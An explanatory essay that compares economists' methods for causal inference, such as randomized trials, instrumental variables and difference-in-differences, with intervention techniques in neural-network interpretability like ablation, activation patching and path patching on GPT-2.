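# Economics' credibility revolution and cheap causal intervention on neural networks

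## What a causal effect is, and what can be changed in a neural network

The credibility revolution is a change in how economists argue that one thing causes another. An economist of the 1970s who wanted to know whether small classes help children would typically fit a statistical model to existing school data and defend the causal reading by appealing to theory or to the statistical method. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) describes how, from the 1980s on, economists increasingly wanted such claims to rest on a randomized trial, or at least on an accident of law or history that worked like one.

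Researchers in a younger field ask causal questions about artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are set by training on data. No programmer writes down how the trained network gets from a question to an answer, so researchers have to discover it afterwards. Most of them call this work mechanistic interpretability. They can change one part of the network, run it again on the same input, and compare the results, which no economist can do with an economy.

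### One outcome is always missing

Suppose a town offers a six-month bookkeeping course and we know, though in reality no one could, what each of four residents would earn in the following year with the course and without it.

| Resident | Took the course? | Earnings with it | Earnings without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | 33,000 | 35,000 | −2,000 |
| Ben | Yes | 27,000 | 29,000 | −2,000 |
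| Carla | No | 27,000 | 26,000 | +1,000 |
| Dev | No | 23,000 | 22,000 | +1,000 |

The causal effect of the course on Ana is the difference between her two earnings figures. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes it as Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u), which is the outcome Y for a unit u under the treatment t, minus the outcome for the same unit under the control condition c. A unit is whatever the cause acts on, such as a person, a school or a plot of land. Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes because either could have happened, though only one did. Ana took the course, so nobody can observe the 35,000 she would have earned without it. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

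The town's own records therefore hold four of the eight earnings figures. An official who averages them finds that the trainees earned 30,000 and the others 24,000, and credits the course with a gain of 6,000. Yet Ana and Ben would each have earned 2,000 more had they stayed away. (Perhaps they gave up half a year of work for a certificate their employers did not need.) The comparison goes wrong because the people who enrolled were the better earners to begin with:

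raw gap = effect on the trainees + gap that would have existed anyway

6,000 = −2,000 + 8,000

Holland derives this split assuming the treatment has the same effect on everyone. When effects differ, as they do here, the split still holds if the first term is the average effect on those who took the treatment.

A confounder is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two are correlated whether or not one causes the other. Ambition, for example, may have made Ana and Ben likelier both to enrol and to earn well. Confounders are common in real data. Angrist and Pischke recall that many studies found children in smaller classes doing worse on standardized tests, even after adjusting for demographic differences. A likely reason is that schools often put struggling children into small classes.

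The people who took the course lost 2,000 each because of it, the people who skipped it would have gained 1,000 each, and the average effect over all four is a loss of 500. Each number answers a different question. A mayor deciding whether to close the course needs the effect on those who took it, while a mayor deciding whether to make it compulsory needs the effect on those who skipped it. The exact quantity a study is meant to measure is called its estimand. Holland warns that when effects vary a lot, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the individual one cares about, and in this table nobody's effect is a loss of 500.

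After choosing an estimand, the researcher still has to show that the available evidence determines its value. This argument, including its assumptions, is called identification. The town's records are not enough, because they fit the table above and fit equally well a town in which Ana and Ben would have earned 24,000 each without the course, so that it really did raise their pay by an average of 6,000. More data of the same kind would not help, but knowing how people came to take the course would. If the town had assigned places by lottery, ambition could not have affected who got in, and in a large enough group the losers' average earnings would be a good estimate of what the winners would have earned without a place. With four people, chance could easily put both high earners on the same side, but a bigger lottery would solve that problem. The research design is the source of variation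 in the cause, here the lottery, together with the comparison that the researcher builds on it.

Lotteries take time and money, and for some questions, such as Angrist and Pischke's example of how immigrants affect a host country's economy, nobody can hold one. Economists facing such questions look for a natural experiment, an event or rule that sorts people almost at random. Even a perfect lottery held in one town during a recession may give a result that doesn't hold in another town during a boom. External validity is the question of whether a finding applies to units, settings or inputs other than those the researcher tested.

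### What a language model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and produces a score for every possible next piece of text, called a token. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which a model might split into "cam", "emb" and "ert".

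The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers that includes information about the token's place in the text. This list is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream, and each token position has its own stream. In each of a series of layers, components read the streams, compute something from them, and add the result back in. Because components add to the total rather than replace it, a component in a late layer can still read what an earlier one wrote. Millière and Buckner compare the stream to a computer's memory, in which different components can use different regions.

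Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do most of the computation. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a match score. It then rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights to average the values. In the prompt "The capital of France is", a head working at the word "is" might give nearly all its weight to "France", bringing information about the country to the position where the model predicts the next word. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

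After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Researchers often use the difference between two logits, say those of "Paris" and "Berlin", as the outcome of an experiment.

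A neural network's weights are fixed once training ends and are the same for every prompt, while its activations are the numbers its components compute as they process a particular prompt. Most experiments in this field change activations and leave the weights alone. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the parts that researchers choose to change, which range from a single number (a neuron, in the paper's usage) through attention heads to the output of a whole layer. Some researchers also work with a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Finding one takes extra tools because it does not correspond to any single part of the original network.

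### Running the same input twice

In an illustration that Millière and Buckner use, a model given the prompt "The capital of Germany is" outputs "Berlin". A second run uses the same prompt but overwrites one component's activation with the value it had when the prompt was about France, and the model outputs "Paris". The weights and prompt are identical in the two runs, as is every activation that does not depend on the overwritten one. Both potential outcomes are observed, so the effect can be computed by subtracting one from the other.

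Mueller and colleagues write that subtraction in a form that is nearly Holland's. For a prompt x, an output measure m and a component z, the effect is

m(x | z = z<sub>1</sub>) − m(x | do(z = z<sub>2</sub>))

where z<sub>1</sub> is the value the component takes when left alone, z<sub>2</sub> is the value the researcher puts in, and "do" marks that someone set the value by force. The unit is this network on this prompt. The ordinary run comes first in the formula, so the sign is the reverse of Holland's, but the quantity is the same kind of thing as the figure in the last column of the table about the bookkeeping course.

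This works because a network is a fixed calculation. In the small example network of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a given input and intervention always produce the same activations and output, and the only randomness comes from the researcher drawing inputs or interventions at random. In practice, hardware may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the last decimal places, and a chatbot usually picks each word at random according to its probability. Comparing logits avoids the random draw.

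Holland observed that some systems let a researcher measure both outcomes one after the other. In his example, someone flicks a light switch, looks at the lamp, and flicks the switch back. The inference assumes that the response does not depend on when the trial happens (temporal stability) and that the first trial does not affect the second (causal transience). Both assumptions are reasonable for a lamp. They are not reasonable for a fourth-grader who has spent a year on one arithmetic programme, since she cannot go back and spend the same year on another, or for a country that has raised its minimum wage, since it cannot relive the same decade without the increase. For a network with frozen weights, both assumptions hold by construction, and a researcher can rerun the unaltered prompt to check that the numbers agree.

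Overwriting an activation also deals with confounding. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses some requests. The activations at a certain layer might predict the refusals very well without causing them, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both. If the researcher sets the activations by hand, the earlier layer no longer influences them, just as ambition doesn't influence who wins a lottery. The earlier layer can still affect the output by routes that bypass the altered activations, but that effect is the same in both runs and cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

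Economists also argue over which variables could be influencing which, and can rarely be sure that they have thought of them all. In a neural network, these connections are known, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says that "the compute graph is the causal graph". Neuroscientists are closer to the economists' position, because they can record from only a limited number of neurons at a time. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, lists as the first advantage of studying such networks that one can get the responses of all neurons to as many stimuli as one likes. *Mechanistic?* (2024) even claims that neural networks, unlike the human brain, can be studied rigorously because researchers can intervene on them.

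That is a large claim to base on intervention alone. Joshi and colleagues hold that statements about what a model would have done on a given prompt under a different intervention remain largely unverifiable. This conflicts with the account above less than it seems to, because a second run does show what happens when particular numbers in the network take particular values. But to find out what would have happened had the model "represented the request as harmful", someone must first specify which numbers make up that representation and what should stay fixed while they change, and rerunning the model can't settle those choices.

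The second run can also mislead when its result is correct. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses overdetermination, an old puzzle from philosophy in which several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. If two attention heads can each produce "Paris" unaided, switching off either one leaves the answer unchanged. Each head then has a measured effect of zero, and a researcher who tests heads one by one will conclude that neither matters. A correct result may also not carry over to new conditions. When an intervention makes a model refuse a set of test requests, Joshi and colleagues caution that this does not show it will do the same against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals), the same problem the bookkeeping course had when it moved to another town.

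Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, found that none of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. They regard such a section as standard in econometrics. The ten papers were hand-picked and coded by one person, so the result cannot show how common the omission is. A follow-up on thirty papers also found no such section, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, where one would be unlikely to appear.

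*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a paradox that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can compute its output for any input and can intervene anywhere, yet still cannot readily use this to predict and control what the whole system does. Economists know far less about the inner workings of an economy, and have spent forty years learning to argue carefully from poor evidence. Does complete access to a network make research on it more rigorous than social science, or does it remove only one of several obstacles?

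## How economists came to require a credible source of variation

Before the credibility revolution, economists who could not run an experiment usually relied on a system of equations. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo set out the statistical basis for this in 1944, and researchers at the Cowles Commission, an institute then in Chicago, developed it over the next decade. Their difficulty was that economic variables often determine one another at the same time. The price of wheat, for example, both affects and depends on how much people buy.

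Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − 2P tonnes of wheat at a price of P, and farmers offer Q = 10 + P. The price settles where the two amounts agree, at P = 30 and Q = 40. An economist who sees only that outcome cannot recover either equation, because countless pairs of lines cross at the same point. Then a drought cuts what farmers offer at any price by 30 tonnes. The market moves to P = 40 and Q = 20. If the drought left the buyers' equation alone, both outcomes lie on it, and its slope is

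(20 − 40) / (40 − 30) = −2

so buyers want two tonnes less for each unit the price rises.

But perhaps the drought also made buyers poorer and shifted their equation to Q = 85 − 2P. The market would then settle at P = 35 and Q = 15, and the same calculation would give a slope of −5 instead of the correct −2. Prices and quantities alone cannot show whether the drought shifted the buyers' equation, so the economist has to assume that it did not. Economists in the Cowles tradition usually justified such assumptions with economic theory.

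Haavelmo complained, in a passage Angrist and Pischke quote, that economists usually have some experiment in mind when they build a theory but "do not describe their design of experiments explicitly". By the 1970s economists were fitting systems of equations by computer, and they often hardly discussed the assumptions needed to interpret the results causally. In 1980 the macroeconomist Christopher Sims objected that the big models of whole economies depended on separating variables determined within the system from those determined outside it, and that the modelers had done little to justify how they separated them.

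Angrist and Pischke's main example of the old style is a study of the death penalty. In 1975 Isaac Ehrlich analysed 35 years of American data and concluded that executions deter murder. The Supreme Court cited his paper the next year when it allowed executions to resume. Ehrlich knew that murders might also affect the number of executions, so he looked for variables that could separate the two effects, as the drought does in the wheat market. He chose past spending on police, total government spending, population and the non-white share of the population. He didn't explain why these should change the risk of execution, or why they should have no other connection with murder.

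### Leamer's complaint and LaLonde's test

In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that "hardly anyone takes anyone else's data analysis seriously". He blamed the number of choices an analyst must make, such as which years to include, which variables to adjust for, and whether to take logarithms. He called the assumptions behind these choices whimsical, because one seemed as good as another. Ehrlich's result, for instance, seemed to depend on including the 1960s, when executions fell sharply and murders rose, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

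Leamer made his point by estimating the effect of the death penalty repeatedly with different sets of control variables and looking at the range of results, a method he called extreme bounds analysis. He chose which variables to treat as essential and which as optional based on what readers with different views about crime might believe. The evidence pointed to deterrence under some of those views, but under others the range was wide enough to include no deterrence. Leamer concluded that the evidence was fragile, though Ehrlich still disputed this in 1999.

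His remedy was sensitivity analysis, which shows how much results change when the assumptions change. It can expose a fragile result, but it can't show that a stable one is causal, because every version of the analysis may leave out the same confounder. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, a critique published two years later, showed that the extreme bounds can be calculated from a standard test of whether a group of control variables belongs in the model, so they add no information beyond that test. It also argued that choosing which variables to vary leaves as much room for arbitrary decisions as choosing which results to report.

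Xavier Sala-i-Martin later extended the idea by running about two million regressions on economic growth. (A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one variable while holding others fixed.) He tested each of 59 candidate explanations alongside every possible set of three others. The fraction of a country's population that was Confucian was one of the most reliable predictors of growth. Angrist and Pischke see no more reason to interpret this result as causal than to trust the death penalty regressions that Leamer criticised.

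A more direct way to test a method is to use it where the right answer is known. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to a year of work training to people with very poor job prospects. The women were on welfare, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders or high school dropouts. The programme had chosen participants at random from those eligible, so LaLonde could compare them with those not chosen. The gain in earnings was about $851 a year for women and $886 for men, according to Imbens and Xu (2024) in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

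LaLonde then set aside the lottery losers' data and worked as an evaluator without a lottery would have had to. He drew comparison groups from two national surveys and used the statistical methods of the day to adjust for differences between them and the trainees. The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, against $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the two surveys. Even when LaLonde narrowed the survey samples to people more like the trainees, the estimates varied widely from one method to the next. Many were large and negative, implying that the training had lowered earnings by thousands of dollars a year. The estimates often looked precise because their margins of error were modest. Tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to identify the models that came close to the lottery result. More elaborate methods that also modelled who joins such a programme came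 somewhat closer, but their estimates still varied considerably.

LaLonde could run this check only because someone had already paid for a trial with thousands of participants. A researcher who uses recorded activations to predict which part of a neural network matters can check the prediction by changing that part and running the network again.

Economists have argued over LaLonde's data ever since. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba limited the analysis to men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. The gain estimated from the lottery in this smaller group was $1,794. They then estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his age, schooling, past earnings and other characteristics would be in the programme, and compared trainees with survey respondents who had similar scores. Their estimates were close to the lottery result. They thought the method worked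 because it discarded the many survey respondents who were nothing like the trainees.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, some of them using machine learning, and the same two surveys, the Current Population Survey and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The trainees earned $8,497 less than the men from the first survey, but after adjustment every estimate of the training's effect was positive, and several were close to the lottery result of $1,794. With men from the second survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they restricted this second comparison to men who closely resembled one another, the estimates became more alike but all turned negative, while the lottery result for the corresponding trainees was a gain of $306. The margins of error were too wide to rule out that these estimates agreed with the lottery result. In LaLonde's original, larger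 sample of men, most of the modern estimates were also negative.

They also ran a placebo test, estimating the training's effect on earnings in 1975, which it could not have changed because it started later. The lottery comparison showed almost no effect, but every non-experimental method showed a large loss, including the methods that had come close to $1,794. The test is not conclusive, because to run it Imbens and Xu had to stop adjusting for 1975 earnings, which a good adjustment may need. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that the trainees and the survey respondents were comparable after adjustment, and without the lottery nobody could have known which estimates to believe.

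The same methods do better when chance has already made the groups largely similar. Imbens and Xu also analysed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s and won prizes of different sizes. Winners of large and small prizes differed slightly, perhaps because some bought more tickets or were more likely to answer the survey. After adjustment, placebo tests on their earlier earnings showed no sign of remaining bias. Statistical adjustment can correct a modest imbalance, but LaLonde's survey respondents differed greatly from his trainees.

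### Four ways to use variation that people did not choose

The simplest design is a randomized trial. The researcher lists the people or places that could receive the treatment, draws lots, treats the winners, and later compares the two groups:

effect = average outcome of winners − average outcome of losers

The key assumption is that winning remains the only systematic difference between the groups until the researcher measures the outcome. In the Tennessee STAR experiment, schools randomly assigned more than 10,000 children in kindergarten through third grade to small classes of about 15 pupils or large ones of about 25. Some children then moved into smaller classes, and others dropped out of the data. Alan Krueger accounted for both problems in 1999 and still found that small classes raised achievement. Several 1970s experiments with a guaranteed income fared worse because many participants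 left or misreported their earnings. Angrist and Pischke concede that a good study without randomization can be more persuasive than a badly run trial.

Sometimes a researcher can randomize an offer but can't make anyone take it up. Suppose the town in the previous section gives out places on its bookkeeping course by lottery. Of the winners, 60% take the course, and 10% of the losers find their way onto it anyway. A year later the winners earn 300 more than the losers on average. The lottery raised attendance by only 50 percentage points, so the effect of taking the course is

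300 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 600

The lottery here is an instrumental variable, and this calculation is the Wald ratio:

effect = (difference in average outcome) / (difference in average treatment)

where both differences are between people with one value of the instrument and people with the other. The wheat calculation was also a Wald ratio. The drought was the instrument, the price was the treatment and the quantity was the outcome.

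The ratio gives a causal effect only if the instrument is as good as random, changes the treatment, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. If losing the lottery discouraged some people from looking for work, part of the 300 would not be due to bookkeeping. Even if all three conditions hold, the result applies to the people whose attendance depended on the lottery, who may differ from everyone else.

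Angrist and Krueger used a much stranger instrument, the time of year a person was born, in their 1991 study of whether schooling raises earnings. People who stay in school longer earn more, but their parents' wealth or their own ability could explain both. Many American states let children start school in the autumn of the year they turned six and leave on their sixteenth birthday. A boy born in January could therefore leave after about nine years and four months, while a boy born in December had to stay for about ten years and three months. Most people stayed longer than the law required, so the average effect on schooling was tiny. Angrist and Krueger used census records, which cover enough people to measure it.

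If, for example, men born in the first three months of the year had a tenth of a year less schooling than other men and earned 1% less, the Wald ratio would divide the earnings gap by the schooling gap and put the return to a year of school at about 10%. This estimate is right only if season of birth has no other link to earnings. The study impressed economists because it found something close to random assignment in an administrative rule not designed for research. Four years later, John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker argued that some of its estimates were biased because it used many instruments that barely affected schooling.

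Rules with a sharp cut-off allow another kind of comparison, called a regression discontinuity. Israeli schools may not put more than 40 pupils in a class, so a year group of 39 usually stays together while a year group of 41 is usually split in two. Angrist and Victor Lavy compared achievement in schools just above and just below such thresholds:

effect = average outcome just above the cut-off − average outcome just below it

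Because not every school followed the rule exactly, they also divided the jump in test scores by the jump in class size, which is the Wald ratio again. They found that pupils did markedly better in smaller classes.

The design assumes that schools just above and just below the cut-off are otherwise alike. To check this, researchers compare pupils' family backgrounds on the two sides, look for an unusual number of schools near the cut-off, and test whether the estimate holds as they narrow the range of enrolments. The data can fail these checks. In Chile, where most schooling was private and classes were limited to 45 pupils, Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen found that class size dropped sharply at the cut-offs, but that the families on either side also differed considerably. Wealthier parents probably had the means and the motive to choose schools just past the cut-off.

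Difference-in-differences is the most widely applicable of the designs, because it needs no lottery and no cut-off, only a policy that changes in one place and not in another:

effect = change in the treated group − change in the untreated group

The two groups may start at different levels, but economists assume that both would have changed by the same amount without the policy. They call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe how the treated group would have changed without the policy, but it is reassuring if the two groups moved together for years beforehand.

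### A minimum wage in one of two neighbouring states

On 1 April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger telephoned 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania in the weeks before the increase and contacted them again about eight months later. An interviewer visited the 39 restaurants that did not respond by phone the second time. Six restaurants had closed permanently and were included in the averages with zero employees. The table gives average employment per restaurant, counting a part-time worker as half a full-time one.

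| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2.76 |

(The last figure comes from unrounded averages.) In the standard theory of competitive markets, a higher minimum wage makes employers cut jobs. But here employment rose by nearly three workers per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between samples, was 1.36, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no effect to a gain of more than five workers per restaurant.

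Most of the 2.76 comes from the fall in employment in Pennsylvania, since New Jersey's restaurants added only about half a worker each. The result therefore depends on the claim that New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost workers if the law had not changed. Card and Krueger thought that likely because a recession was hurting the whole region.

They also checked the result by comparing restaurants within New Jersey. Some already paid $5.00 an hour or more, so the law made little difference to them. Those restaurants lost 2.04 workers on average, close to the loss in Pennsylvania, while those that had been paying $4.25 gained 1.32. If something else had boosted business across New Jersey that year, the higher-paying restaurants should have benefited too.

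Other results were less clear. Card and Krueger could no longer rule out an effect of zero when they compared only restaurants in the same part of the state, or in their main analysis of percentage changes rather than numbers of workers. They had also called 11 restaurants twice by accident, which gave them a rough measure of the survey's reliability. Judging by the differences between the two sets of answers, about 30% of the variation in their employment figures was noise. They cautiously concluded that they had found no sign the increase had reduced employment.

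In *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, David Neumark and William Wascher checked Card and Krueger's telephone data against payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same four chains. Changes in employment varied three times as much in Card and Krueger's full sample as in the payroll data, which suggested that managers had given rough answers over the phone. In the payroll data, employment in New Jersey fell 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania after the increase.

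Card and Krueger pointed out in their published reply that Richard Berman of the Employment Policies Institute, a Washington think tank critical of minimum wages, had first assembled these records. *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* (Card and Krueger, 1998) also raises a more technical objection. Some restaurants reported their payroll weekly, some every two weeks and some monthly, and the trends in these groups were strikingly different, possibly for seasonal reasons. After adjusting for this, Card and Krueger found no difference between the two states in the growth of hours worked.

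After the exchange, there was little reason to believe that the increase had created three jobs per restaurant, and no firm evidence that it had destroyed any. But it was a better argument than the one about the death penalty, because both sides compared the same two states. They could argue about whose records were more accurate and settle part of the dispute with more data. Ehrlich and his critics had argued at length about whether to use logarithms and which years to include, but had rarely asked whether the variation in executions could reveal a causal effect.

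### Why better designs changed the field

Angrist and Pischke attribute the credibility revolution mainly to economists' search for better research designs. They give some credit to sensitivity analysis, larger datasets and more robust statistical methods, but note that rapid growth in computing power in the 1970s had not made results much more believable. A clear design also makes sensitivity analysis more useful, because it shows which problems to check for. A researcher using an instrument should check whether it affects the outcome other than through the treatment, and one comparing two states should check whether their trends differ. Neither has to try every combination of control variables.

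In 2005 John Donohue and Justin Wolfers examined whether the death penalty affects murder by plotting more than half a century of homicide rates in the United States and Canada. The two rates moved roughly together, even though American death penalty policy changed sharply over the period. This suggests that the policy changes had little effect on murder, although only a large effect would stand out from the usual fluctuations. Readers can see both the comparison and this limitation in a single graph.

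Angrist and Pischke documented the change in attitudes by searching an index of economics publications for phrases such as "identification strategy" and "research design". They found 19 uses from 1970 to 1989 and 742 from 1990 to 2009. These counts don't account for growth in the number of publications, and Angrist and Pischke admit that a study can use the phrase "research design" without having a good one.

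Angrist and Pischke's explanation is itself a causal claim, and both of them took part in the events. The nearest thing to a comparison group is macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. Sims harshly criticized its models in 1980, but many macroeconomists responded by turning further towards theory. They experimented on artificial economies that they had adjusted to resemble real ones. Angrist and Pischke think this can clarify what a theory implies but provides no direct evidence of an effect in the real world. By their account, researchers in both fields were told that their results weren't credible, but progress was much faster where they adopted new designs. This fits their explanation, though macroeconomists also had a harder problem, since they have few economies to compare and can't assign recessions at random.

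Some macroeconomists did find usable variation. Christina and David Romer read the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings to find events that looked like good experiments in monetary policy, and concluded in 1989 that tighter money has large and lasting effects on the economy. Other economists objected that the credibility revolution made researchers choose questions because a neat design was available. Defenders of theory-based models said that a measured effect explains little without a model.

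The Nobel committee recognised the new methods twice in three years. In 2019 the economics prize went to Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer for using experiments to study how to reduce poverty. In 2021 David Card received half of the prize for his studies of the labour market, and Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared the other half for their work on drawing causal conclusions from natural experiments. Krueger, who had worked on both the minimum wage and the quarter-of-birth studies, had died in 2019.

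### How far the methods have spread

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), in *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, searched for the vocabulary of the new methods in working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American network of economists, through May 2024. About 40% of papers now discuss identification explicitly, a share that has been flat since 2016. The share that mention an experimental or quasi-experimental method was still rising in 2024. It was about 55% in applied microeconomics, which covers fields such as labour, health and education, compared with 38% in finance and a little over 30% in macroeconomics and the remaining fields. The shares in finance and macroeconomics were roughly the same as those in applied microeconomics ten to twelve years earlier.

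The designs haven't spread equally. Difference-in-differences grew fastest and accounts for much of the change in finance. The count for finance is inflated, though, because it includes "event studies", a name that financial economists also use for a different method. The use of instrumental variables has hardly changed since 2000, and they appear in about 30% of papers in applied microeconomics. Randomized trials and laboratory experiments were about equally uncommon in all three groups in 2003, but by 2024 they had risen to 20% in applied microeconomics.

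A paper can mention a method without using it, or use it for only one of its claims. In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) therefore tried to count individual claims. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the first 30 pages of each of 44,852 working papers from 1980 to 2023 and list the relationships each paper claimed and the evidence for them. The model did this nine times per paper, and they kept the claims that appeared in at least four of the nine lists. They counted a claim as causal if it rested on one of the four designs above or on synthetic control, which compares one treated place with a weighted mix of untreated ones.

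The causal share of claims in the average paper was 7.7% in 1990, 8.6% in 2000, 21.5% in 2010 and 31.7% in 2020. In papers published after 2000, it averaged 41.9% in health economics, 22.1% in finance and 12.9% in macroeconomics. The macroeconomics figure is low partly because Garg and Fetzer do not count estimates from theory-based models as causal, however carefully a paper defends them.

Some of the model's labels look doubtful. It classified 10.5% of the papers from 1980 as using difference-in-differences, while Angrist and Pischke treat a study from 1985 as an early example of work in that spirit. If the model overcounted such methods in old papers, the true rise may have been steeper than the measured one.

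Economists also seem to reward causal evidence. Garg and Fetzer found that a paper with twice as many causal claims was about 1.4 percentage points more likely to appear in one of the five leading journals; the average chance was 11%. Having more claims without causal evidence was associated with little change in that chance or a slight decrease. These are correlations, and better economists may simply write papers with more causal claims. In the average paper of 2023, about two thirds of the claims still rested on theory, description, correlation or some other kind of evidence rather than on the new methods.

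## How to intervene on a network, and what it costs

Economists need a lottery, a cut-off or a change in the law to create the variation that lets them compare two outcomes. A researcher with a neural network on her own computer can create that variation herself, so she starts by deciding which component to change and what to replace it with.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked through these decisions on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. They called this task indirect object identification and generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

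They used the logit difference as their outcome, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since many other words can follow "to", but the logit difference compares only the two names.

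### Removing what a head contributes

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Later components may depend on a head's usual output as if it were a constant, so replacing it with zero can disrupt them even if the head contributes nothing to the choice of name.

They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of other sentences. Each of those sentences had three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Because no name appears twice, the average contains no information about which name is repeated. It does keep what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name at all. They averaged within each template so that the replacement always came from a word with the same grammatical role.

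An average may still be a value that the network never produces, much as no family has 1.9 children. Resample ablation avoids this by using the head's activation from another input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer it because more interpretability projects have used it. They also ran their experiments with zeros and found that the choice of replacement can change the results.

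### Copying activations between two prompts

Activation patching uses a matched pair of prompts. Here the clean prompt is the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". If the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, the two runs are 7 points apart. The researcher saves the activations from the clean run. She then runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one head's activation with its saved value, and computes the rest of the network from there. If the logit difference rises to −1.5, that head's clean activation has restored 2 of the 7 points. She repeats this for every head.

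She can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see how far the difference falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can disagree about a head that works together with another:

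| | Clean activation of one head into the corrupted run | Corrupted activation of one head into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both heads | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either head is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

Patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the pair above, both the right answer and its place in the sentence change. If the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer is still "John", but it comes first in the sentence, as "Mary" does in the clean prompt. A head that only passes on the position of the repeated name has the same information in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like this for exploring what a component does, and changing all the names to check that a proposed circuit leaves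 nothing out.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this kind of experiment to wide attention in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They borrowed it from a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. A drug, for example, may affect a patient's health directly and also by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. The intermediate steps they studied were neurons and attention heads in GPT-2, and the outcome was gender stereotyping. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through one component, they kept the prompt about the nurse and set that component to its value from the prompt about the man. A small share of the components accounted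 for much of the effect.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to study how models recall facts, such as which city the Colosseum is in. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda note that few researchers still corrupt prompts this way, partly because the model can still answer correctly if the noise is slightly weaker. Writing a second prompt by hand also gives researchers more control over what changes.

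### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Patching an early head also changes every later component that reads from it, so the experiment cannot show whether the head affects the answer directly or through others. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these routes. To test the path from one head, the sender, to a later component, the receiver, they did the following:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
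2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value.
3. Record what the receiver would compute from this altered input.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

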